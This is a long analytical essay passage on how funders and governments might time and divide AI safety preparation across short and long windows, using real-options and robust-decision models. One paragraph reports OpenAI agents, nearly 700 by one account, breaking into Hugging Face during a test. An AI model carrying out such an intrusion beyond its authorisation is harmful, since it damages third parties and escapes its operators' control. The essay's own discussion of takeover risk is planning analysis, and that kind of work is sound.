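A funder seldom pays for a whole two-year project on the first day. Majd and Pindyck (1987), in *Time to build, option value, and investment decisions*, studied projects that can be built only so fast and earn nothing until they are complete, but whose investor can adjust spending as news arrives. Each payment then buys the option to make the next one. The investor can stop whenever the finished project no longer looks worth the remaining cost, which shrinks as the work goes on. Standard valuation methods fix the spending plan at the start, so they don't account for this flexibility. In their calculations, as in McDonald and Siegel's, a project must often be worth at least double its cost before it begins.

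Paying in stages makes an early start safer. Suppose the funder pays 0.5 at the beginning of the two-year project and 0.5 a year later, just as the decisive evidence arrives. Starting now costs only 0.5 if the evidence is unfavourable or the window has opened. If the funder would pay in stages either way, starting now beats waiting a year at every rate between about 0.07 and 0.94, a far wider range than 0.19 to 0.54. At a rate of 0.61, starting now is worth 0.84 and waiting is worth 0.59. The first stage of a secure facility might be its design and permits. A statute is harder to divide because it protects nobody until it is complete.

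Long construction times can also change how uncertainty affects the decision. The bad news principle holds only if an investor who waits for good news can start earning as soon as it arrives. In 1996, Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange showed that when construction takes long enough, more uncertainty can make a firm invest sooner.

Suppose a finished factory earns either 2 or 0 in a year, with equal probability, for an average of 1. If the range widens to 4 or −2, the average rises to 2, because the owner can close the factory in a bad year. A firm that could build instantly could wait for a good year and start earning immediately. But if building takes five years, a firm that waits for good conditions spends the good years building, and greater uncertainty has doubled the average income it gives up for each year of delay.

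Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000), in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, estimated the size of this effect for an electric utility that must meet uncertain demand and pays a penalty for either a shortage or idle plant. When construction took one year, uncertainty made the utility build later and build larger plants. When it took eight years, uncertainty affected the best plan much less, and for plausible inputs it made the utility build slightly earlier and build smaller plants. If the firm doesn't discount the future and construction takes longer than a certain threshold, the best plan is the same as it would be without uncertainty.

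In the model, the decision to build depends only on *committed capacity*, the total capacity running or under construction. Every plant already under construction will be finished before one started today, so how far along each is makes no difference. A safety funder looking for gaps should likewise count the work that others will have finished by the time a new project could be ready.

Greater uncertainty hastens investment only up to a point, however. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, reworked the 1996 model so that it could be solved exactly. With a short lag, uncertainty always reduces investment. With a long enough lag, investment first rises with uncertainty and then falls, and a longer lag widens the range of uncertainty over which it rises.

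These results only modestly support early safety work. The reversal for the utility is slight, and uncertainty about AI may be great enough to put a funder on the falling side of Maoz's curve. The models also concern uncertain demand and include neither the date nor the length of a window. A power station that opens a year late can still sell electricity for decades, while a safety technique that arrives after the window may be worthless. The reasoning that carries over best is that a planner can learn little from today's news about conditions at the end of a long project, and so gains less by waiting for a bit more of it.

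### What better information would be worth

A planner can measure the value of information by comparing the best plan with it to the best plan without it. In the 100-unit model, learning the window's length before dividing the budget raises the average benefit from 10.33 to 12.07. Because benefit is the square root of work done, this gain is equivalent to a 37% larger budget. The organisation could spend up to 27 of its 100 units to learn the length and still break even.

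Nobody can know the window's length for certain, but a fallible forecast might still help. Suppose a forecaster predicts either 6 or 24 months and is right with the probability shown.

| Reliability of the forecast | Average benefit | Equivalent increase in budget |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 10.33 | None |
| 60% | 10.51 | 4% |
| 80% | 11.29 | 19% |
| 100% | 12.07 | 37% |

A forecast that is right 80% of the time provides more than half of the possible gain, because it justifies committing entirely to either fixed preparation or flexible capacity. One that is right 60% of the time changes the plan less and provides little of the gain. All these figures assume that the forecast arrives while there is still time to complete the fixed preparation. An accurate forecast on the day the window opens would help the organisation use its reserve, but it would be too late to change the split between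 fixed preparation and flexible capacity.

Cook made a comparable estimate for the date in December 2022, using the spending model from the previous section. He compared a short timeline, with a median of 2027 for AGI, with the distribution on the forecasting site Metaculus at the time, which had a median of 2039. A funder that went from being almost certain of the longer timeline to almost certain of the shorter one, and changed its spending accordingly, would raise the discounted probability of success by 40%. A change in the other direction would raise it by 20%. These are proportional gains in Cook's measure of success, so they cannot be compared directly with the figures in the table above. The gains were largest when making AGI safe was hard and smallest when it was easy, probably because a funder facing an easy problem can do well on almost any schedule.

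Cook is inconsistent about which mistake is worse. In his summary, people who learn that AGI is nearer than they thought gain more, but in his analysis, the people who gain most are those who are mistakenly confident that it is near. He was also less confident in these results than in his earlier ones. The 20 to 40% range is best read as the rough value of correcting a large error about the date.

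In the same model, correcting the probability of the short timeline by less than ten percentage points brings little or no gain, and even a move from 40 to 60% hardly alters the spending schedule. A planner who gives the short timeline a 75% chance has a median of 2028, and one who gives it 25% has a median of 2033, so ordinary disagreements among informed people can fall within the range where more accuracy would help only modestly. Cook thought that funders were spending too slowly on either timeline, so more research on the date would not have changed his advice to spend faster.

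Information about the date is therefore valuable mainly to people who are very confident and wrong, and they are the least likely to look for it.

### Whether the information will arrive in time

Stokey (2013) found that delaying an investment is rational when the uncertainty is likely to be resolved fairly soon. Toby Ord doubts that this applies to AI. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he argues that uncertainty about the date of transformative AI will very probably last until it arrives, when only the bluntest responses will remain. He defines transformative AI as systems that could take over the world if misaligned and that are doubling the rate of scientific progress, which places it nearer the end of the window than the beginning. His median estimate for its arrival is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three to a hundred years away.

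If Ord is right, D in the rule is as long as the wait for the window. Waiting is then worth nothing for any project that would take longer than the window, and the funder should commit to whatever has positive value today. In the standard example, that means committing at any rate below 0.80.

Ord applies the first half of the rule to writing a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He sees a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within that time, so the project keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. When someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, he guesses that it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI. Work done now is also worth more because AI safety is more neglected today than it is likely to be later, and in some cases he expects this to matter more than the chance of finishing too late.

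He is, however, wary of approaches tailored to present conditions, because the later AI arrives, the less the world will resemble today's, with different companies, technologies and governments. The rule can be extended to include this effect. If finished work loses a fraction g of its value each year until the window opens, V must be multiplied by h/(h + g). Cook and Corlouer assumed that research loses 3% a year and influence 25%. When h is 0.045, research keeps 60% of its value on average and influence keeps 15%. When h is 0.61, they keep 95% and 71%. A funder who expects a late window should commit early to work that lasts and postpone most work that would need constant renewal.

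A report from RAND, an American policy research organisation, puts more weight on watching for signs. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend contingency plans with explicit triggers for reassessment. They give two examples, an AI system that completes a software project of several weeks on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would mean revising the assumptions behind plans for a late arrival. (Language models drafted most of the report, which RAND's researchers directed and checked.)

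Sarma and colleagues disagree with Ord less than it seems. They also expect experts to keep disagreeing until events settle the matter, and they reject waiting for consensus. They caution against "trip wires" that automatically set off a response, partly because AI has already passed professional examinations and saturated difficult tests without any dramatic change in policy. The right response to a milestone depends on circumstances nobody can specify in advance. Their triggers are occasions to review a plan, which can be necessary long before the date is certain.

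They also don't want everything to wait for a trigger. Security rules should respond when someone demonstrates a dangerous capability, before the system is on sale. Help for displaced workers can respond to actual job losses, but governments need to build the systems for delivering it first, which takes years of legislation and administration. They add that if the shortest forecasts are right, much of this preparation won't be ready in time, which favours actions that people can complete quickly. The rule also favours quick actions when opening rates are high.

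They take the cost of preparing too much seriously. Resources spent on a speculative danger can't be spent on present ones, and anyone can defend almost any safety spending by pointing to a possible catastrophe. The rule has the same weakness, since a large enough V makes nearly every project look worth starting. A funder should therefore compare projects with one another and ask whether each would produce its claimed benefit.

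### How close the triggers are

Neither of RAND's example triggers had clearly been met by autumn 2026, though both were much closer than when the report appeared.

The first requires AI to finish several weeks of software work unaided. METR usually measures AI systems by the length of task they complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. In March 2026 it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated that length at 16 hours or more. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) adds that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Two working weeks are 80 hours, or 2.3 doublings from 16. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports a doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, task length would reach 80 hours in about nine months, around the end of 2026. Anthropic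 expects AI to be able to do tasks that take a person weeks in 2027 if the trend holds.

A trigger at 80 hours is therefore beyond the range of the best-known scale. An agent that completes a task half the time is also only weakly autonomous. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

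Whether the second trigger has been met depends on what counts as automating research. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, which would satisfy a loose definition. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company used a stricter definition and estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. By that measure, Anthropic was about halfway to the trigger in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, people still supervised the work, and the figure covers only one company.

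Other parts of RAND's assessment aged quickly. Early in 2026, Sarma and colleagues described leading models as well below expert level on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the benchmark's hardest tier, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Sarma and colleagues also described models as having limited ability to carry out complex operations on their own in security-related fields. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (August 2026) puts the number involved at nearly 700. A funder who reviewed its assumptions once a year would have missed both changes, and Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive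 in the late 2020s.

Companies also hold much of the best evidence. Outsiders know the 26% figure because Anthropic chose to publish it. To address this, RAND proposes a standard way for companies to track how much of their research AI performs, in a form they could share with governments, but it expects individual companies to hesitate for competitive reasons. Until such a system exists, D depends partly on when a company decides to release its numbers.

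The more serious difficulty is that a trigger at 50% automation would fire at about the time the window opens. A foundation could use it to decide when to release its reserve, but it would come too late to start work with a long lead time. A lower threshold would give some warning, though perhaps not much. On Anthropic's measure, a trigger set at 10% would have fired between February and August 2026, less than six months before the share reached 26%.

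For work with a long lead time, a funder can pay for the first stage now and use the trigger to decide whether to pay for the second. If the trigger fires, part of the lead time has already passed. If it hasn't fired by the review date, the funder can slow or stop the work, having paid only for the first stage.

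## Building a portfolio that does acceptably across short and long windows

The calculations so far all rely on probabilities. The 100-unit model assumes that 6-month and 24-month windows are equally likely. The rule for slow projects requires an opening rate, and published forecasts of that rate differ by a factor of about twenty. Planners who don't trust such numbers still have to divide their budgets.

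Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, use the term deep uncertainty for situations where analysts don't know, or decision-makers can't agree on, how the main forces interact, how likely the possible futures are, or how good each outcome would be. Preparing for the window involves all three. Forecasters dispute whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress through software alone, and nobody has a record of past windows from which to estimate the odds of a short one. People could also disagree about how much a month of protection is worth in a frantic window compared with a slow one.

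### Three rules for dividing the 100 units

In the model, an organisation puts x units into fixed preparation and keeps the rest flexible, and its benefit is the square root of the protective work done. If short and long windows are equally likely, expected benefit is highest when x is 33. Two other well-known rules for choosing x don't use probabilities.

Leonard Savage, a statistician, proposed making the largest regret as small as possible. The best plan for a 6-month window is to fix everything, for a benefit of 10. The best plan for a 24-month window is to keep everything flexible, for a benefit of √200, or 14.14. Any other plan has a regret of

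- 10 − √(40 + 0.6x) in the short window
- 14.14 − √(200 − x) in the long window.

More fixed preparation lowers the regret in the short window and raises it in the long one, so the larger of the two regrets is smallest where they are equal. This happens at about 47 units of fixed preparation, where both regrets are 1.76.

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed choosing the plan with the best worst case. In this model the short window never yields more work than the long one, so the worst case is the short window, which yields √(40 + 0.6x). This is highest when the organisation fixes all 100 units.

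| Plan | Benefit in a 6-month window | Benefit in a 24-month window | Average benefit | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flexible | 6.32 | 14.14 | 10.23 | 3.68 |
| 33 units fixed (highest average) | 7.75 | 12.91 | 10.33 | 2.25 |
| 47 units fixed (smallest regret) | 8.24 | 12.39 | 10.31 | 1.76 |
| All fixed (best worst case) | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 4.14 |

A planner who maximises expected benefit relies on the probabilities being right, and here a modest change in them overturns the plan. As the chance of a short window rises from 43% to 62.5%, the best amount of fixed preparation goes from nothing to everything. A planner who knows only that the chance is between 40 and 60% might choose the plan with the highest expected benefit under the least favourable odds in that range. That plan has 87 units of fixed preparation, so even this cautious approach depends heavily on where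 the range ends.

A planner who minimises regret assumes that what matters is how far a plan falls short of the best one for the future that occurs. In this case, the average benefit is only about 0.1% below the maximum. But the rule doesn't take account of evidence about the odds. The 47-unit plan is also what an expected-benefit planner would choose if the chance of a short window were 53%, so someone with good reason to think that short windows are rare should not follow it.

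The best plan also depends on how the planner measures benefit. If regret means lost units of work, without the square root, the best plan has 37.5 units of fixed preparation instead of 47.

A planner who protects the worst case assumes that no gain in a good future can make up for a loss in the worst one. Compared with the regret plan, fixing everything gains 32 units of work in the short window and gives up 53 in the long one. Under this rule, a single future can also determine the whole plan. Suppose the planner adds a possible 6-month window in which the fixed work doesn't suit the AI systems. Only flexible capacity helps there, so the planner would now keep all 100 units flexible.

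### How an unused plan can change the choice

Regret has a stranger defect, which is that adding an option can change how it ranks the others. *Lemon Tart or Ice Cream?* retells an anecdote about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who chose lemon tart over apple pie in a restaurant, then switched to apple pie when the waiter mentioned that there was also ice cream. The ice cream should have no bearing on which of the other two he prefers.

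Minimising regret can produce the same switch. Suppose a supplier offers the organisation a contract for AI labour that would use its whole budget. The contract would deliver nothing in a 6-month window, for a benefit of 0, and 256 units of work in a 24-month window, for a benefit of 16. It is worse than every plan in the table under all three rules, but the offer raises the best possible benefit in the long window from 14.14 to 16, which raises every other plan's regret there.

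| Plan | Largest regret without the offer | Largest regret with it |
|---|---|---|
| 33 units fixed | 2.25 | 3.09 |
| 47 units fixed | 1.76 | 3.61 |

The 33-unit plan now beats the 47-unit plan, and the best split falls to about 23 units. Anyone who can add proposals to the list can therefore influence the choice with proposals they don't expect the organisation to adopt. A planner who uses regret should decide which plans are realistic before doing the calculation, and check whether removing any of them changes the result.

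A better plan can make the choice of rule less important. Putting 10 units into readiness spending and keeping 90 flexible gave 72 units of work in the short window and 180 in the long one. The 47-unit plan gives 68 and 153, and the 33-unit plan gives 60 and 167. The readiness plan beats both in either window, so it is preferable to them however likely each window is. If the organisation also moves 16 of the 90 flexible units to fixed preparation, its largest regret falls to 1.33. Putting everything into fixed preparation is still best only under the worst-case rule.

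### Testing plans against many futures

Robert Lempert and others at RAND developed Robust Decision Making, a method that focuses mostly on finding better plans. Analysts ordinarily start with a forecast and work out the best response. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes the reverse, which is to start with a plan and look for the futures in which it fails.

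The decision-makers first agree on their goals, the available plans and the main uncertainties. Analysts then run a computer model of each plan under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions, and use statistical software to find the conditions that best separate success from failure. The group uses those conditions to improve the plans or add new ones, then runs the model again, repeating the process until it settles on a robust plan. A robust plan is one that does well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures.

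The 2003 book explains why both people and computers are necessary. People are good at seeing patterns and inventing solutions, but they also overlook inconvenient facts and persuade themselves of falsehoods. A computer can search a huge number of cases for a counterexample to what the group believes.

A small version of the method is possible by hand. Suppose the window may last 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and flexible capacity may take 1.5, 3 or 6 months to redirect. The fixed work either suits the AI systems of the window, in which case each unit yields 1, or it yields nothing. That makes 24 futures. If the window lasts W months and redirection takes L months, each unit of flexible capacity yields

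(W − L) × 4/45,

or zero if that is negative. With a delay of 1.5 months, this gives the same yields as before, 0.4 in a 6-month window and 2 in a 24-month one. The organisation's goal is at least 60 units of protective work.

| Plan | Futures in which it meets the goal (out of 24) |
|---|---|
| All flexible | 10 |
| 33 units fixed | 11 |
| 47 units fixed | 11 |
| All fixed | 12 |
| 60 units fixed, 40 flexible | 15 |
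| The same, with a review after 30 units of fixed work | 17 |
| The same, with a review after 15 units of fixed work | 19 |

Without a review, the 60–40 plan fails in nine futures, all of which combine unsuitable fixed work with a window of a year or less. These failures suggest adding a review partway through the fixed work. The organisation spends half the fixed-work budget, checks whether AI systems are still of the kind it expected, and if they aren't, spends the other half on work that suits them. With this change, the plan succeeds in two of the nine futures. If the review comes earlier, when only 15 units have been spent, it succeeds in two more. The plan still fails in the five futures where the first stage is wasted and the window lasts six months or less.

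This exercise has two weaknesses that larger exercises share. First, it counts futures without estimating their probabilities, and treating every future as equally important is itself a judgement about their likelihood. Second, the ranking of plans depends on the goal. If the organisation needed 100 units of work, the 60–40 plan without a review would succeed in only three futures, while fixing everything would succeed in twelve. The benefit of a review also depends on the window's date, because the replacement work has to be ready before the window opens.

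RAND's analysis of federal terrorism insurance shows what the method can add when nobody can supply probabilities. In 2007 the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a guarantee that compensated insurers after very large attacks. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had concluded that it would cost taxpayers money. They assumed that without the guarantee, a future Congress would not compensate uninsured property owners.

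RAND's analysts varied 17 assumptions over thousands of runs and found that the two most important were the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and how much Congress would pay the uninsured. The guarantee would save taxpayers money at almost any level of compensation above zero, and Congress renewed it. Politicians could still disagree about how a future Congress would behave, but they could see that the case against the guarantee depended on the extreme assumption that Congress would pay the uninsured almost nothing.

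In the 100-unit model, keeping everything flexible gives the highest average benefit of the four plans in the first table if the chance of a short window is below 46%. The 33-unit plan is best from 46 to 51%, the 47-unit plan is best from 51 to 58%, and fixing everything is best above 58%. A board that can't agree on an exact figure may still agree that the chance is above 58%.

### A plan that changes when conditions do

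Robust plans are often adaptive, with rules for changing course as information arrives. In the 2003 book's main example, about economic growth and the environment over a century, no fixed strategy was robust.

Lempert and colleagues describe a more practical case, that of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water to a fast-growing part of Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan would have increased groundwater use by 75% and recycled water use by 600%, but ignored climate change. In 2007 RAND helped the agency test the plan in 200 cases running to 2030. The cases differed in factors such as future climate, the cost of imported water and how well the agency carried out its plans. The agency counted the plan as failing if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above its best estimate.

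The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 cases. Costs were high when rainfall fell by at least 10%, the share of rain that soaked into underground reserves fell by at least 3%, and climate change reduced imports more than expected. If any one of these changes didn't happen, the plan usually did well enough.

RAND then tested an adaptive version that began with the same investments. Every five years, the agency would compare projected supply with projected demand and take corrective action if the gap exceeded a set threshold. This alone cut failures from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose an adaptive plan that also expanded recycling and the storage of surplus water early on, which left 25 failures. Making all the proposed improvements at the start would have prevented almost all failures, even without later updates, but that plan would have been the hardest to carry out.

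These results come from a model, and RAND is reporting on its own method. They do not show that the agency's customers ended up paying less. But other water suppliers have since found the approach useful enough to adopt. RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study* describes one that has tested its long-term plans this way since 2010.

The case supports adaptive plans more strongly for the years before the window than for the window itself. Water shortages usually develop slowly enough that a review every five years can detect them, but a 12-month window could open and close between reviews. The agency also knew which corrective actions were available and had the authority to take them. An AI safety plan that consists only of "reassess if progress accelerates" doesn't identify any corrective actions or give anyone the authority to take them.

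### How far anyone has done this for AI

Very little work of this kind exists for AI. A 2026 project proposal calls for software that would generate tens of thousands of AI governance scenarios and test policies against them, perhaps with a consultancy to adapt the model to each think tank. Its author knew of nobody already doing this. A serious difficulty, according to the proposal, is that companies and governments may keep the relevant information secret until it is time to react. An adaptive plan would then get its signal too late, and organisations would have to prepare for many futures that never happen.

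Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, makes a broader case for these methods in a period of rapid change. He argues that relying on predictions can undermine trust and lead to worse decisions when experts are sure to be surprised. That seems a fair description of AI forecasting, but he doesn't provide the model needed to test AI policies.

Chapter 6 of RAND's report on AGI forecasting, by Sarma and colleagues, comes closest to applying this approach. It sorts policies by how much they depend on when advanced AI arrives. Some are worth having whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050. For governments, these include technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking progress and forums for international coordination. These abilities are general, so they should remain useful even if AI systems come to work on different principles.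 Other policies make sense only for particular arrival dates, and RAND advises governments to state openly which dates they are assuming.

RAND sorts policies by date. The last column of the table extends the sorting to the window's length.

| Policy | How it depends on the date | How it would fare in a short window |
|---|---|---|
| Technical expertise, evaluation and tracking | Useful for any date | Helps only if it already exists |
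| Strict safety requirements in the near term | Assumes an early date | Helps only if already in force |
| Waiting to see how jobs are affected | Assumes a later date | Job losses could outpace retraining |
| Support for domestic AI research, computing and talent | Should continue whatever the date | Too slow to change much |

RAND's categories come from judgement. Nobody ran the policies through a model to see where they fail, so "robust" is a weaker claim here than it was for the water plan. Sarma and colleagues say that the right timing differs by field. For security, they recommend assuming the earliest plausible date, which is close to planning for the worst case, because being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability would be far worse than building evaluation facilities too early. For the economy, they would mostly wait for measurable effects.

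The risks of preparing too much include badly designed regulation, which could favour large companies that can afford to comply, obstruct open-source developers, or hamper the use of today's AI for defence. These harms are easy to miss because nobody can count the innovations that never happened.

A policy that suits every date can still be controversial for other reasons. Support for domestic AI research, for example, makes sense to someone who wants the United States to stay ahead, but someone who fears that faster progress will bring the window forward may oppose it whatever the date. Considering a range of dates won't settle this disagreement, because it is about how AI development works and which outcomes matter most.

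### The case for a broad portfolio

In an essay for Forethought, a research organisation, Toby Ord considers how people working on AI risk should divide their efforts between early and late dates. His own forecast has a median of 2038 and an 80% range of three to a hundred years, and he thinks everyone's should be about as broad. One reason is that well-informed people disagree so much that anyone with a narrow range must give very little credence to colleagues who are about as likely to be right. The other is that many of the forecasters are very uncertain themselves.

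He uses Daniel Kokotajlo as an example because people associate him with early dates. At the time of the essay, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all mental tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would happen by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. In terms of American presidencies, that meant a 28% chance in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later than that. A government that planned only for the most likely term would probably be planning for the wrong one.

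Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society do more to hedge against an early date. By this he means giving early dates somewhat more weight than their probability alone would justify, because the world would be least prepared for them. He criticises ministers who hear that experts are uncertain and then pick whichever plausible date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts say it might not.

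He suspects that specialists in AI safety make the opposite mistake. They already hedge strongly against an early date and may even be betting on it. He thinks they probably undervalue work that takes five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field, building an organisation, training students or rising through a government department.

Ord estimates that a five-year book project keeps 80% of its value after accounting for a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives first. A 20% discount would change someone's decision only if their second-best option were nearly as good.

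The 80% figure depends on Ord's forecast. At the AI Futures Project's initial rate of at least 0.61, the same book would keep at most 5% of its value, while at the LEAP panel's rate of 0.029 it would keep about 87%. These rates are for different milestones, but the gap is wide enough that anyone who expects a very early date would have to accept the argument for a broad distribution before finding the calculation convincing.

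Ord has also seen slow projects succeed firsthand. In 2009 he and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities and now has more than 10,000 members. Ten years ago, when Allan Dafoe described his plan for a field called AI governance, Ord didn't know what he meant. Hundreds of people now work in it. These examples show how valuable a slow project can become, but they are weak evidence about the chance of success, because Ord doesn't compare them with slow projects that failed. They also all took place in years that we now know were free of transformative AI.

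His essay is about the date, but some of his advice would change with the length of the window. A new research field is still useful in a long window, since its members can direct AI labour. In a window of a few months, only the people and ideas already in place would help.

### Comparing 2027, 2035 and 2045

People often argue for focusing on early dates, even unlikely ones, because a person can do more good if AI arrives early. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a Forethought research note by Mia Taylor and William MacAskill, examines this argument for three dates when AI research might become fully automated: the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Full automation is close to the opening of the window. Taylor and MacAskill define leverage as the impact someone can expect to have if a given date is right, regardless of how likely that date is.

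For work to prevent a takeover by AI, they calculate impact as

reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if there is no takeover.

People who favour early dates usually consider only the first term. Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the second by multiplying four probabilities: that nobody seizes nearly all the world's power, that no other catastrophe does lasting damage, that people with good enough values have influence, and that society reflects on its values and reconciles them. The table gives their results on a scale where 1 means certain success.

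| | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | 2035 compared with 2027 | 2035 compared with 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 1.29 times | 1.93 times |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 | 1.54 times | 1.58 times |

They think an early date increases the risk that a very small group takes power, while a late one gives authoritarian governments, especially China's, more influence. By their estimates, someone who could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case should focus on 2027 instead only if they could lower it by at least 1.29 to 1.54 points in that case.

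The researcher then has to account for how likely each date is. If 2035 seems three times as likely as 2027, the reduction in the 2027 case must be about four to five times as large as the reduction in the 2035 case. If 2027 seems three times as likely as 2035, it only needs to be about half as large.

The figures are not robust. Taylor describes three of her four sets of probabilities as "illegible guesses". Her published probabilities for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not 0.14, and this correction would reduce the last ratio in her row from 1.93 to 1.75. Both of them say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the highest value on an early date. The method is still useful because preventing a takeover is worth more if the rest of the future is likely to go well, so a comparison of dates has to include both.

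Taylor and MacAskill conclude that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should focus on early dates. If the window opens soon, there will be too few people who already understand the problem and no time to train more. They think funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, because tens of billions of dollars would be difficult to spend well within a year or two, whereas over eight years a funder can help organisations grow. They also note that the effective altruism community, which supports much of this work, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. At those rates, its resources would grow twofold to sixfold between the end of 2027 and the end of 2035.

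For work that aims to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, they tentatively recommend planning for 2045. Such work matters only if AI doesn't take over, and they think a takeover is less likely if there is more time to prepare.

In their note, Taylor and MacAskill expect a late window to last longer, because AI could speed up its own progress in several ways and the fastest are likely to come first. Improving software, for example, is faster than building more chip factories. If each improvement in AI is hard to achieve, progress will also be slow both before and during the window. In a longer window, a funder would have more time to hire AI workers, who would all be equally skilled and need no recruitment process.

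If they are right, a planner should adjust the odds of a short window according to when it opens. Suppose the chance of a 6-month window is 70% if it opens in 2027 and 40% if it opens in 2035. In the 100-unit model, the organisation should then fix everything for 2027 and keep everything flexible for 2035. Fixed preparation is mainly useful for an early, short window, and money kept in reserve is mainly useful for a late, long one. But an early window leaves little time to finish fixed preparation, which is a reason to begin with the parts that are quickest to complete.

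### The case for concentrating on an early date

The best argument for concentrating on early dates doesn't require them to be likely. If the window opens soon, people must do the relevant work now or never, but if it opens late, they can prepare after the early years have passed. Concentrating on the early case therefore preserves the option to prepare for both, which concentrating on the late case gives up.

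Suppose an organisation must choose what to do for the next five years. The window opens within that time with probability p. Work aimed at an early window is worth A if the window does open early. Work aimed at a late window is worth B if it starts now, but loses a fraction ℓ of that value if it starts in five years. Starting with the early work is better if

p × A > (1 − p) × ℓ × B.

With Ord's 1 in 5 chance and equal values for A and B, ℓ must be below one quarter. So even someone who thinks an early window has only a 20% chance should prepare for it first, as long as postponing the other work for five years would reduce its value by less than a quarter.

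Other considerations raise A. Fewer people will have had time to work on the problem, so each contributes more. They also know which companies and kinds of AI system they are dealing with. Taylor and MacAskill note that many safety researchers now work at or alongside the leading companies, and could lose that influence if governments or Chinese developers take the lead. If disaster is unlikely overall, most of the danger may be in the early cases, when the world is least ready. If A is three times B, early work should come first as long as ℓ is below three quarters.

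The argument is weakest for work that compounds. If a research field grows by 10% a year, a five-year delay leaves it 38% smaller at any later date. At 25% a year, it is 67% smaller. Both losses are between one quarter and three quarters, so the disagreement between Ord and those who favour early dates depends largely on how fast slow projects grow and how neglected early work is. The case for concentrating on the early date is strong for a single report or piece of software, which someone could produce just as well in 2031, but much weaker for training people and building institutions.

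Someone who considers disaster very likely may also reject the argument. If an early window is almost certain to end badly, extra work may hardly improve the odds and could do more good in the late cases where success is still possible. The S-shaped curve in Cook and Corlouer's model implies the same.

### Why a small organisation can specialise

Ord's advice is about the combined work of everyone who wants the transition to advanced AI to go well, so it doesn't imply that every person or organisation should split its own time between preparing for early and late dates.

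Suppose early and late windows are equally likely, and the benefit in each case is the square root of the work the whole community has done for it. The community has devoted 80 units to the early case and 20 to the late one. One more unit adds about 0.028 to the expected benefit if it goes to the early case and 0.056 if it goes to the late one. An organisation with 10 units should therefore put all of them into the late case. Splitting them evenly would make its own portfolio look more balanced but add less to the expected benefit.

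A large funder faces a different problem, because anyone with at least 60 units can close the gap alone. With 100 units, it should put 80 into the late case and 20 into the early one, which brings both totals to 100. Which case to favor also depends on the odds. If the chance of an early window were above two thirds, the next unit should go to the early case even though it already has four times as much as the late one.

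The same reasoning applies to the criteria at the start of this section. A small foundation that minimises its own regret will split its money among all the options. If all small foundations do this, none may have enough money for a secure facility or enough staff to be ready to use AI labour on the first day. The community could reach the same overall mix if some members only built and others only held reserves. A specialist will look foolish in some futures, which would hurt its reputation but would be little evidence of whether the community was well prepared.

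Specialising also lets people use their advantages. An employee of a leading AI company or a senior official may have influence now that they will lose in a few years, so they have reason to concentrate on early dates. A school student can do little before 2028 but might run a research group by 2040. These people could agree on how likely each window length is and still be right to prepare for different ones.

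To specialise well, an organisation has to know roughly what everyone else is doing, and nobody has measured this properly. Ord sees many more appeals for work aimed at very early dates than at late ones, but says he doesn't know the full portfolio. If a hundred small organisations read the same forecast and all move into the neglected area, they will leave a new gap behind them. Any one of Anthropic's founders could now shift the balance of the whole field with a single funding decision.

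Organisations could reduce both problems by publishing when each major project assumes the window will open and how long it will last. A funder could then see, for example, that dozens of groups are preparing for a window in 2027 and almost none for one that opens in 2035 and lasts three years.

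## Building government capacity to regulate or halt AI before deciding to use it

A small foundation can specialise because other funders may cover what it leaves out. Nobody can cover what a government leaves out, since only a government can order a company to hand over documents, open its models to inspectors or stop selling them. A government can prepare for these actions years before deciding whether to take any of them, so its preparations are real options. The table gives rough judgements about four kinds of preparation.

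| Option | Cost of holding it | Cost of using it | Lead time | What could make it lapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal powers over AI models | Effort to pass the law, uncertainty for companies | Lost benefits of restricted AI, court cases | Years | Repeal, a court ruling, outdated definitions |
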